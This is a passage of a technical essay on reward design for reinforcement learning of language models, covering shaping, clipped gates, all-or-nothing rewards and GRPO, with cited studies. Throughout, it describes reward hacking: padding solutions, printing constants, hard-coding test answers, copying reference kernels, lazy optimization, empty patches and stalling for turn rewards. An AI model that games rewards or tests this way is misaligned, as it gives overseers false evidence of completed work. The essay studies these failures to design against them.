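A gate deliberately changes how the reward ranks policies, so that an attempt earns more than a copy. No reward with a policy-invariance guarantee could do this, because the guarantee rules out such a reversal. A designer who trusts the base reward but finds it too sparse can use shaping, but if they think it ranks the policies wrongly, they have to change it.

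In practice, the guarantee allows the potential to be unreliable. Müller and Kudenko train theirs on the judgements of a small vision-language model, which compares two images of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to the goal. If the model often picks wrongly, the robot learns more slowly, but the best policies stay the same. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses a model trained on such judgements as the reward itself, so a systematic error changes which behaviour earns the most. Errors in a gate's partial score can have the same effect.

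### One answer, one reward

Shaping looks like a natural way to give partial credit on the table. The designer makes complete repair the base reward, so that copying earns nothing, and uses the share of correct cells as the potential. But the policy takes only one action, which is to return a table, and that action ends the episode. The potential is 0.90 at the start and 0 at the end, so every answer receives the same shaping reward:

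γ × 0 − 0.90 = −0.90.

A half repair gets no more than a copy, and the −0.90 cancels in GRPO like any other constant.

A designer might drop the terminal condition and let the returned table keep its score s as its potential. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is then s − 0.90, the plain difference s − b.

| Answer | Complete repair only | With shaping, terminal potential 0 | With shaping, terminal potential s |
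|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Failed repair | 0 | −0.90 | −0.05 |
| Half repair | 0 | −0.90 | +0.05 |
| Complete repair | 1 | +0.10 | +1.10 |

The last column gives partial credit, and an honest attempt averages 0.18 there, against 0 for a copy. The honest attempt scores higher only because a complete repair earns an extra point. The plain difference alone favours copying.

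Splitting the answer into tokens doesn't make shaping useful under standard GRPO. A designer could define a potential for every half-written table, but GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, computed from the answer's total reward, which is still −0.90. Shaping can only help a learner that gives different amounts of credit to different steps.

### Many steps

Now suppose the policy edits the table over several turns and is scored after each one. If it breaks ten good cells and then restores them, the score goes from 0.90 to 0.80 and back to 0.90. With γ = 1, the change in potential is −0.10 for the drop and +0.10 for the recovery, so the loop earns nothing. If the designer clips each step's improvement at zero, the drop gives zero reward and the recovery earns 0.10. That equals the improvement from repairing the whole table, and the policy can earn it again by repeating the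 loop.

This is the exploit from the bicycle example. Clipping negative changes to zero makes honest attempts worthwhile when there is a single answer. When the clip applies at every step, however, an agent can earn reward without net progress by repeatedly losing progress and regaining it, because the losses are never subtracted from the gains.

The γ in the shaping formula prevents a smaller exploit of the same kind. If the learner discounts by 0.99 but the designer uses Φ(x′) − Φ(x), an agent that moves from a potential of 0.80 to 0.90 and back earns 0.10 − 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.001. With γ included, the potential the agent gives up at the end cancels any gain from looping before it finishes.

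Two changes keep the clip but stop the agent from collecting reward repeatedly by looping. The first gates only the final state, giving a reward of max(0, final score − 0.90) when the episode ends. The second rewards a step only when it sets a new best score, with the best score starting at 0.90. The table compares them on five short episodes, without the division by 1 − b.

| Scores during the episode | Clip at every step | Gate on the final score | New best scores only | Unclipped changes |
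|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90, 0.97, 0.90 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The clip at every step pays twice as much for a complete repair that begins with vandalism as for one that doesn't. (The last column shows shaping before the episode closes. Dropping to a terminal potential of zero then costs the final score, which brings every row to −0.90.)

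Gating the final state measures what the user receives, and every route to that state earns the same reward. But an episode of forty edits gets only one reward. If the policy fixes seven cells and breaks seven others on its last turn, it earns nothing and gets no indication of which turn broke them.

Rewarding each new best score gives credit as soon as the policy makes progress, and the total can never exceed 0.10, since it equals the best score reached minus 0.90. But the policy keeps that credit even if its score later falls. In the fourth row, it keeps 0.07 after undoing its own work. This is harmless if the system saves and returns the best version, but exploitable if it returns the last one. The reward also depends on the best score so far, so the policy needs that score as an input to predict what its next edit could earn.

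A noisy scorer is a bigger problem. If a judge model's scores for the same table have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten scores for an untouched table averages about 0.93, so a policy could earn 0.03 just by having the table scored repeatedly.

One-time bonuses for milestones are a coarse version of rewarding new bests. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards that language models wrote for small grid worlds, where an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They note that a one-time bonus stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which route it prefers. Repeated bonuses are worse because they can give the agent a reason to delay the end of the episode.

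Rewards of this kind have no invariance guarantee and can do worse than no shaping. In LavaGap, a navigation task, agents trained on a reward that the model wrote in one attempt succeeded 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for agents trained on only the original sparse reward. Each figure is an average over ten runs, which varied by about 20 points either way. Some of the generated rewards also used the environment's interface incorrectly, so loops may not explain the gap.

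Designers can also combine a gate with shaping by using the clipped improvement of the final table as the base reward. Shaping then gives credit along the way and preserves the gate's ranking of policies. The potential is the clipped improvement of the current table, divided by 1 − b, and is zero once the episode ends. A policy whose score goes 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 earns 0.5 for the first edit. The second edit ends the episode, so it earns the base reward of 1 minus the potential of 0.5, or 0.5. Breaking cells and restoring them earns no net reward. This addresses the main weakness of gating the final state, provided the training method can use credit for separate steps.

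### Clip and Delta

Language models that reason in steps have a version of the bicycle's problem. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added such scores to a reward for correct final answers in mathematics. The model learned to pad its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. One padded solution received a reward of 146.42, although the scorer gives each step at most 1. Unlike the bicycle, the model didn't have to go backwards before earning the next reward, because the scorer rewarded each step's quality and not any change.

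Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

min(step score − η, 0).

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.5 earns −0.3, so extra steps can never add reward. This is the reverse of a gate, because it treats all steps scoring above η the same and penalises those scoring below it.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives only the reward for a correct answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. The sum telescopes to the first step's score, however many steps follow.

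Delta has the opposite sign to shaping, so a fall in the score earns a positive reward. But PPO, the training method used with Delta, credits each step with the rewards from that point onwards, and under Delta these add up to the step's score plus the reward for the final answer. Padding later in the solution therefore can't raise the credit of earlier steps. Delta doesn't have shaping's guarantee, though. The model chooses the first step, and the total reward depends on that step's score, so two solutions with equally correct answers can earn different amounts.

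The researchers tested all of these on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages of problems solved, first when the model always picks its most probable next token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Most probable tokens | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus raw step scores (after one epoch) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
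| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on raw step scores wrecked the model within one pass through the data, and both remedies prevented that. It is much less clear whether the repaired step scores add anything. When the model picked its most probable tokens, Clip and Delta together gained 0.86 points over rewarding only correct answers for this model. For the other five models, the difference ranged from a gain of 0.68 points to a loss of 0.42. Gao and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, and differences this small could be noise.

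### Robots that stay where the view is good

A reward given at every step for being near the goal encourages a robot to stay nearby without finishing. *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) encountered this problem with a module that corrects the actions of a robot policy whose own weights stay fixed. At each step, the system retrieves a similar moment from past experience and rewards the module if the robot's next camera view resembles what followed in that memory. A robot whose view already matches can get this reward by standing still.

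The final reward gives similarity itself a weight of 0.1 and improvement in similarity, clipped at zero, a weight of 20. It also includes a small reward for movement, a time penalty of 0.01 per step, and an anti-idling penalty, with a weight of 20, for views that are already similar but aren't improving. Removing the anti-idling penalty worsened performance on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

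Because the clipped improvement is a gate at every step, moving away and coming back yields a net reward under their formula, though less than the weight of 20 suggests. Suppose the reference view stays the same, similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and recovers, and consecutive views have a similarity of 0.95. Moving away gives a reward of about −0.80, because the anti-idling penalty grows as similarity falls. Coming back gives 1, the maximum for a step. The net reward is about 0.20, whereas standing still for two steps at 0.90 gives −0.02.

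Wu and colleagues don't report any robot moving back and forth in this way. Their system retrieves a new reference at every step, which probably makes such a loop hard to sustain. On four real-world tasks, their module raised the average success rate from 25.8 to 70.2 per cent, and successful episodes took fewer steps than before, so any wasted motion cannot have been severe.

### Differences in step scores under GRPO

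The theorem doesn't establish whether shaping is worth the extra computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, examined this for mathematics problems in 1,668 training runs on six small models, though some runs tested a different intervention. They cut each solution into six segments. At each of the five cuts, the model wrote four continuations. They used the fraction that reached the correct answer to estimate how promising the solution was up to that point, and credited each segment with the change in this estimate from its start to its end.

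With γ = 1, that is the shaping formula, with the estimated chance of success as the potential. If one segment lowers that chance and the next restores it, the second gains no more than the first lost. Singh and colleagues apply the difference directly to the segment's own tokens, on top of GRPO's usual advantage, so it affects training even though the differences would cancel if summed over the whole answer.

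The table gives accuracy relative to standard GRPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percentage points. The learned predictor in the last two rows replaces the continuations with an estimate from the model's internal activations.

| Source of the step scores | Compared at equal | Difference | 95% interval | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | number of updates | +1.5 | +1.0 to +2.1 | 12 |
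| Four continuations per cut | generated tokens | −14.3 | −16.0 to −12.7 | 5 |
| Four continuations per cut | training time | −7.8 | −8.8 to −6.8 | 12 |
| One continuation per cut | generated tokens | −6.8 | −7.6 to −6.0 | 12 |
| One continuation per cut | training time | −2.2 | −2.8 to −1.7 | 12 |
| Learned predictor | generated tokens | −0.4 | −1.2 to +0.3 | 24 |
| Learned predictor | training time | −1.2 | −1.7 to −0.7 | 24 |

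The continuations used 91 per cent of the tokens. On the same token budget, standard GRPO made 584 updates and the version with step credit made 50, so a small advantage per update could not make up the difference. The table's comparisons at equal training time stop when the faster method runs out of tokens, which is early for the version with four continuations. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a test with longer answers and gave each method as much time as standard GRPO needs to use its full token budget. Over eight runs per method, the version with four continuations per cut still trailed standard GRPO by 3.3 points (interval 2.4 to 4.3). The version with one continuation per cut trailed by 1.1, with an interval that included zero.

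These results apply only partly to tasks like the table. Counting correct cells takes almost no compute, so comparing methods at equal updates is more relevant there than comparing them at equal tokens. At equal updates, step credit scores a point and a half higher. However, the learned predictor also uses few tokens, and it produced no clear gain.

Too much weight on step credit can also reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment with a different training recipe, Singh and colleagues centred and rescaled the credits within each answer, so they were no longer plain differences in potential. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of standard GRPO when the credits had a low weight, but ended 12.4 points lower when they had a high weight (interval 8.7 to 16.1, eight runs). This happened even though the credits still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve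 accuracy. The researchers think the model over-optimised the added reward.

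## Paying only for complete success

A designer who worries that a model will over-optimise partial credit can stop offering it. On the table of 100 cells, an all-or-nothing reward favours an honest attempt over a copy, as the clipped improvement does. The designer also doesn't have to score the untouched input or decide whether to add a margin. A policy that always returns a half repair gets 0 instead of 0.50. If the designer cares only about complete repairs, the training reward is the same as the true reward, so the conflict between a proxy and the true reward that Skalse and colleagues describe can't arise.

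All-or-nothing reward also asks for less foresight. To set a gate, the designer must know which effortless answer scores highest, and there may be several candidates: the input, an empty answer, a constant, a program that recites the examples in its prompt. An all-or-nothing reward gives zero to all of them, including any that nobody thought of, provided they fail the check somewhere. (Where the policy gives a single answer, potential-based shaping adds nothing to this reward, because the extra term cancels.)

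The argument holds only if the check is demanding. If a programming problem has a single test, a program that just prints the expected output counts as a complete success.

### A payment for programs that run

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to program in languages with little training data, such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. A program normally got a reward of 1 if it printed the right output for every test input and 0 otherwise. To compare this with partial credit, they trained Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on competitive programming problems in Lua. In two runs, they also gave 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed the wrong output.

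The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test, on the LiveCodeBench-X benchmark and on 105 held-out problems from Codeforces, the source of the training problems.

| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench-X | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success only | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

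During training, the model's reward from the 0.2 partial credit grew faster than its reward from complete success. In the outputs the researchers inspected, the model often labeled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

The fall on LiveCodeBench-X may be partly chance. Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same main settings scored 19.87 and 21.58, although they may have used an earlier version of the training problems. Even the partial-credit runs did much better than the untrained model, which scored 11. The fall of about ten points on the held-out problems is harder to explain by chance, but there is only one all-or-nothing run to compare with.

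A short calculation shows when printing a constant is worthwhile. On a problem where "0" is wrong, printing it always earns 0.2. An honest program earns 1 if it works, 0.2 if it runs and gives a wrong answer, and nothing if it crashes or runs out of time. Write q for the chance that it works and c for the chance that it crashes or times out. The constant has the higher expected reward when

0.2 > q + 0.2 × (1 − q − c), or equivalently c > 4q.

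On a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, the constant earns more reward on average than honest programs do if more than a fifth of those programs crash or time out. A model learning an unfamiliar language could easily fail that often. A judge model found syntax errors in 55 per cent of a sample of the untrained model's programs in OCaml, another of the project's languages.

A progress gate would have removed this partial credit. The trivial baseline here is the program that prints a constant, so b = 0.2, and no program can score between 0.2 and 1. The clipped improvement is (0.2 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0 for a program that runs but fails and (1 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1 for one that works. The all-or-nothing rule gives the same rewards, so the experiment supports both rules equally.

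The two rules would give different rewards if the partial score were the share of tests passed. Suppose a problem has ten tests and six of them expect the output "NO". A program that always prints "NO" scores 0.6, and the designer can find this baseline by looking up the most common expected output. A program that passes eight tests earns 0.5 under the clipped improvement and 0 under the all-or-nothing reward.

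Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and the model learned to write the expected answers into its program. A gate set at the best constant's score would still reward this whenever the memorised answers pass more tests than the constant does. To prevent that, the designer would have to think of the memorising program and score it as a baseline too, whereas an all-or-nothing reward withholds credit if the memorised answers fail even one hidden test.

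Some models can learn from an all-or-nothing reward even if they rarely earn it at first. In the project's Fortran experiments, the untrained Qwen 3 4B solved the training problems in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, but all-or-nothing training raised its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench-X from about 0 to 15 per cent. A weak model may still never earn the reward. Two smaller models did not improve on the Codeforces problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

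### When a likely half-success stalls training

A constant answer is worthless, so a designer shouldn't reward it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rewarding answers of middling quality can also hold training back, even when the best answer earns more, because policy-gradient training favours answers the model already gives often.

In the simplest case they analyse, the model answers a single prompt, and each possible answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit. A higher logit makes the answer more probable. Under policy-gradient training, the logit of an answer y grows at the rate

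π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. A common answer with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare answer with a large one.

Suppose a policy gives one answer, a complete repair, 1 per cent of the time and another, a half repair, 30 per cent of the time. The remaining 69 per cent is spread thinly over many answers that earn nothing. V is 0.16 if the half repair earns 0.5, and 0.01 if it earns nothing.

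| Answer | Probability | Growth of logit if a half repair earns 0.5 | Growth of logit if a half repair earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete repair | 0.01 | +0.0084 | +0.0099 |
| Half repair | 0.30 | +0.1020 | −0.0030 |

With partial credit, the half repair's logit grows about twelve times as fast as the complete repair's. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the complete repair at first becomes even rarer, although it earns twice as much. Once nearly every answer is a half repair, V is close to 0.5, so the half repair has almost no advantage. The complete repair is too rare to have much influence, and training nearly stops. A gate at the untouched table's score doesn't prevent this, because the clipped improvement also gives a half repair 0.5.

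Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If the best answer starts with probability p, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) when the middling answer keeps its reward, and at most on the order of 1/p when that answer earns the minimum reward. Ignoring constants, keeping the middling answer's reward therefore slows training by a factor of at least p^(−1/13), which is only about 2 when p is one in ten thousand. The real slowdown could be much larger.

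How much the middling answer slows training also depends on what it has in common with the best answer. If making the middling answer more likely also makes the best one more likely, training can pass through it without getting stuck. If it makes the best answer less likely, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the best answer. A half repair probably requires most of the same skills as a complete repair, so it is a better candidate for partial credit than a program that prints "0".

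The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B and GRPO. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave credit only if it satisfied both.

When the untrained model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints started out about equally likely, both rewards tended to work. But Shang and colleagues also found uneven pairs that the model learned quickly with partial credit, including some it failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. A large gap in starting probabilities therefore suggests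 that learning may stall with partial credit, but a designer would need a trial run to find out.

### Exact success in practice

Luo, Tan and colleagues released the programming model DeepCoder-14B-Preview in 2025, after training it on about 24,000 problems. *Open, Compact Code Generator*, an article about the release, reports that a program earns a reward only if it passes all 15 of a problem's hardest tests (those with the longest inputs) within 6 to 12 seconds. The team also removed problems with fewer than five tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this approach keeps the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only the simple cases.

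The model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0 to 60.6 per cent, close to the 60.9 per cent of OpenAI's o3-mini at its low-effort setting. That gain came from the whole training recipe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The starting model already solved about half of the benchmark, so complete success was common. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* reports that the team filtered some of the problems by difficulty before training, which reduces the number of groups in which every answer earns zero. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model trained on problems from the same three collections, also with an outcome-based reward.

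Designers sometimes choose exact success even when a task comes with a graded score. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to buy a product that matches a customer's request. When it buys something, the environment calculates

s = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1),

where the type match lies between 0 and 1, and "price met" is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the customer asks for three attributes and one option. A product of the right type that is cheap enough but matches nothing else scores 1/5 = 0.2, and one that lacks a single attribute scores 0.8.

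Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VH-GPO*, used this score for evaluation but not for training. Their training reward is 10 for a purchase with s = 1 and 0 for anything else, minus 0.1 for each badly formatted action. One of their agents, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with standard GRPO, averaged an s of 0.86 and bought exactly the right product 71.6 per cent of the time. Its failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 0.51, so training on s would have given them about half of full credit. Li and colleagues compare training methods only under their own reward, and do not test whether training on s would have produced more or fewer exact successes.

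### Outcome gates

An outcome gate keeps some secondary credit but withholds it until the main outcome is good enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, call their version Gated Reward Accumulation. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to fix faults in software over at most 15 turns. The outcome reward has four levels:

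- −2 if the agent never submits its work
- −1 if it submits without having changed anything
- 0 if its patch (the set of changes it submits) fails the tests
- 10 if the patch passes

Each turn can also earn up to 0.4, made up of 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

If the designer adds these rewards together, an agent can score higher by stalling than by submitting a patch. An agent that makes 15 valid searches and never submits gets 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4.0, while one that submits a wrong patch on its eighth turn gets 8 × 0.4 + 0 = 3.2. A model that Sun and colleagues trained on this sum learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns.

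With the gate, the turn rewards count only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0. The agent that keeps searching now gets −2, and the one with the wrong patch keeps its 3.2. (Their formula, read literally, also withholds the turn rewards at exactly 0, but their description of the settings implies that any non-empty patch is enough.) To earn the turn rewards, an agent therefore has to edit the software and submit the result, but it doesn't have to solve the problem.

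The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and kBench-50, a set of crashes in the Linux kernel. The completion rate is the share of attempts in which the agent submitted its work, and the modification rate is the share in which it changed the software before submitting. Only the last column for each benchmark measures solved problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training | SWE-bench: completion | SWE-bench: modification | SWE-bench: solved | kBench: completion | kBench: modification | kBench: solved |
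|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 | 86.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |

The gate clearly prevented the collapse that the plain sum caused, but it did not make the model better at solving problems, and the share solved on SWE-bench Verified stayed at one in 500. The paper's headline figures for that benchmark, 93.8 per cent completion and 23.8 per cent modification, come from different points in training. After 100 steps, the modification rate was lower than before reinforcement learning began.

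After 75 steps, the agent submitted unchanged software in 71.4 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench Verified (93.8 − 22.4), up from 28.0 per cent. Submitting an empty patch like this is equivalent to returning the table untouched. The outcome reward is −1 for an empty patch and −2 for not submitting, so an empty patch earns the highest reward in a group where no attempt changes anything. Giving empty patches −2 as well would remove this incentive, much as a progress gate would, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

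Sun and colleagues varied the threshold for the turn rewards. With a threshold of −2, the model always receives them, and both completion and modification rates fell to zero after 75 steps. With a threshold of 10, it receives them only when it solves the problem, and both rates improved more slowly than with a threshold of −1, where it receives them for submitting anything. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the turn rewards can help. But because this model almost never solved a problem, a threshold of 10 left it with little to learn from except the differences between scores of −2, −1 and 0, which are a form of partial credit.

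## Whether the exploit moves to just above the threshold

A gate removes the reward for copying, but the next easiest answer may take almost as little effort. In the table of 100 cells, one of the ten bad cells might be an obvious slip, such as a negative age. A policy that fixes only that cell scores 0.91. Under the clipped improvement, it earns 0.10 every time, which is less than the 0.20 that an honest attempt averages when it succeeds one time in five. If the success rate drops below one in ten, fixing only the easy cell earns more. Under the hard gate, fixing only the easy cell earns 0.91, and only a policy that fully corrects more than 91% of tables can beat that.

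A gate can train a policy to beat the baseline by as little as possible, and the strength of this effect depends on how much reward small gains earn. Most of the evidence comes from GPU code, where the baseline is the running time of a reference program.

### Copies that run at 1.0x

Kevin's training tasks come from KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems. Each problem supplies a working reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and asks for a faster program that computes the same thing. Baronio and colleagues give an incorrect program 0 and a correct one

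0.3 + (reference time / program's time).

A program that calls the reference is correct and runs at 1.0x, so it scores 1.3. On 100 held-out tasks, with eight rounds of revision per attempt, the untrained QwQ-32B, working honestly, produced a correct kernel in 11 per cent of attempts. Its average speed was 0.08x, counting failures as zero, so its average score was about 0.11, even taking the best kernel from each attempt. After training, it produced a correct kernel in 46 per cent of attempts and averaged 0.40x, which gives a score of about 0.54. Copying the reference would still have scored higher, so starting with a stronger model narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

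In early runs with smaller models, some of the copies called PyTorch's own version of the operation. Others wrapped a broken kernel in a try-except statement that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed, or inherited the reference program's code and added nothing. To block these copies, Baronio and colleagues gave zero to any program that contained PyTorch's neural-network modules, the words "try" or "except", or the word "pass".

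QwQ-32B's exploit was subtler. Some tasks chain several operations together, and the time savings come from fusing them into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. The model fused only simple operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any response that used a PyTorch functional operator. Their reward had no gate, but the objection predicts this kind of program, which is no longer a copy but does almost none of the computation itself.

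### Lazy optimization

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, call this behaviour "lazy optimization". They trained models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language. The reward was 1 plus the speedup for a correct program, with the speedup capped at 3, and zero for an incorrect one. During training, the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share that reached a 1.2x speedup levelled off after about 100 steps. In one lazy program, the model wrote a kernel for a summation that took 0.014 per cent of the GPU time and left everything else to PyTorch.

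The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct and reached each speed on KernelBench's Level 2, whose tasks chain several operations. The first row shows the 8B model after training on examples but before reinforcement learning. The Dr. Kernel rows include the remedies described below.

| Model | 1x | 1.2x | 1.5x | 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
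| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 13.1 | 3.0 |

AutoTriton, an earlier model, has the widest relative gap between the first two columns, but its training rewarded only correctness, so it had no speed threshold to exploit. In the 8B model, which is better evidence, reinforcement learning added 37.2 points at 1x, 22.8 of which lie between 1x and 1.2x.

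Some of that crowding probably comes from the tasks, since many programs may have only a little time to save. GPT-5, which was not part of this training, has 18.1 points in the same band. Liu, Xu and colleagues also measured speed against torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler, which is much harder to beat. Against it, the 14B model reached 1x on 23.5 per cent of programs but 1.2x on only 1.9 per cent, while GPT-5 reached 1x on 22.1 per cent and 1.2x on 3.6 per cent. The harder baseline lowered the success rates, but a larger share of the successes fell just above the threshold.

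Liu, Xu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. The software that generates answers and the software that computes updates can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so the team discarded answers where the probabilities differed noticeably. Training became smoother, but the share at 1.2x still levelled off.

They then changed the reward. A correct program now earned

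1 + speedup + (time spent in the model's own kernels / total GPU time).

The last term is almost zero for the summation kernel and 0.86 for a better program that the paper analyses. The paper also filters the training data by this ratio, discarding every program below 0.3, keeping every program above 0.4, and keeping those in between with a probability that rises with the ratio. Discarding a lazy program stops it from influencing the model but doesn't penalise it.

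With both changes, the share of programs reaching a 1.2x speedup rose well above its earlier ceiling. The table's increase from 5.6 to 20.0 per cent covers all of the reinforcement learning, so the two changes account for only part of it. The filter is itself a gate, but it measures how much of the running time is spent in new kernels. A trivial edit can make a program slightly faster than the reference, but getting that share to 30 per cent takes real work.

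However, the new reward can favor a slower program over a faster one. A program that runs entirely in its own kernels at half the reference's speed earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, while a lazy program at 1.2x earns about 2.2. The ratio outweighs the difference in speed here, although Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the speed term dominates because the ratio can't exceed 1. The higher share at 1.2x suggests that training mostly avoided this problem. A designer who borrows the formula could avoid it altogether by adding the ratio only for programs faster than the reference.

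### One success in a group of eight

Standard GRPO makes small gains more attractive than their rewards suggest. As with the single attempt among seven copies, a lone success in a group of eight always gets the same advantage. If it earns r and the others earn nothing, the group's mean is r/8, its standard deviation is r√7/8, and the r cancels:

(r − r/8) / (r√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

An answer that fixed one cell is reinforced as strongly as one that repaired the whole table, unless its group contains gains of different sizes. If a group has one complete repair, one answer that fixed one cell and six that earned nothing, the clipped improvement gives the complete repair an advantage of +2.63 and the one-cell fix −0.11. But when complete repairs are rare, few groups contain one.

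Suppose a policy fixes only the easy cell 10 per cent of the time, completes the repair 1 per cent of the time and otherwise earns nothing. If training only subtracted the group's mean from the reward, the complete repairs would get slightly more total positive push than the single-cell fixes, because each earns ten times as much. When training also divides by the standard deviation, the single-cell fixes get about 7.5 times as much total positive push as the complete repairs.

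A designer can leave out the division, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *AMDKernelVault* when they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD's graphics processors. With the division, small differences in reward produced large, erratic updates and training collapsed. They call removing it critical, but their ablations don't give a benchmark score for a run that kept it.

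Skipping the division by the standard deviation does not fully prevent the exploit. Liu, Xu and colleagues also skip it, subtracting only the group average, and lazy optimization still appeared. Small gains are still far easier to find than large ones, and if a policy finds them ten times as often, training will reinforce them often.

### Noise and the margin

Running times vary between measurements, so a copy will sometimes appear faster than the program it copied. Suppose the measurement error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The table shows how often a copy passes the gate by chance.

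| Margin | One copy clears the gate | At least one of eight copies does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| σ | 15.9% | 74.9% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 16.8% |
| 3σ | 0.1% | 1.1% |

With no margin, at least one copy earns a reward in nearly every group of eight. With a margin of two standard deviations, this still happens in one group in six. If only one copy clears the threshold by luck, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives it an advantage of 2.65, however small its lead.

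Whether this teaches copying depends on the rest of the group. If all eight answers are the same text, the advantages add up to zero, so the updates cancel. Mixed groups can reinforce copying, because a lucky copy earns some reward while a failed honest attempt earns none. Under a hard gate with no margin, copying then looks better than any type of attempt that clears the gate less than half the time.

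The clipped improvement limits the damage because a copy that beats the baseline by luck usually does so by only a little. With no margin, a copy earns 0.4σ on average. If the measurement noise σ is 2 per cent, that is 0.008, the same as the average for an honest attempt that reaches 1.2x once in 25 tries and otherwise fails. A margin of 2σ cuts the copy's average to about 0.0002. These are average rewards, however, and dividing by the standard deviation brings back much of the problem.

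Better measurement reduces the margin a designer needs. If the errors are independent, averaging four timings halves σ. Liu, Xu and colleagues run only one task at a time on each GPU, so that programs don't compete for it. In their Triton evaluations, Liu, Huang and colleagues clear the processor's cache before each timed call and take the median of repeated runs. Baronio and colleagues found that many KernelBench inputs were so small that launching the kernel took up much of the running time. They enlarged those inputs, which makes a real improvement easier to detect.

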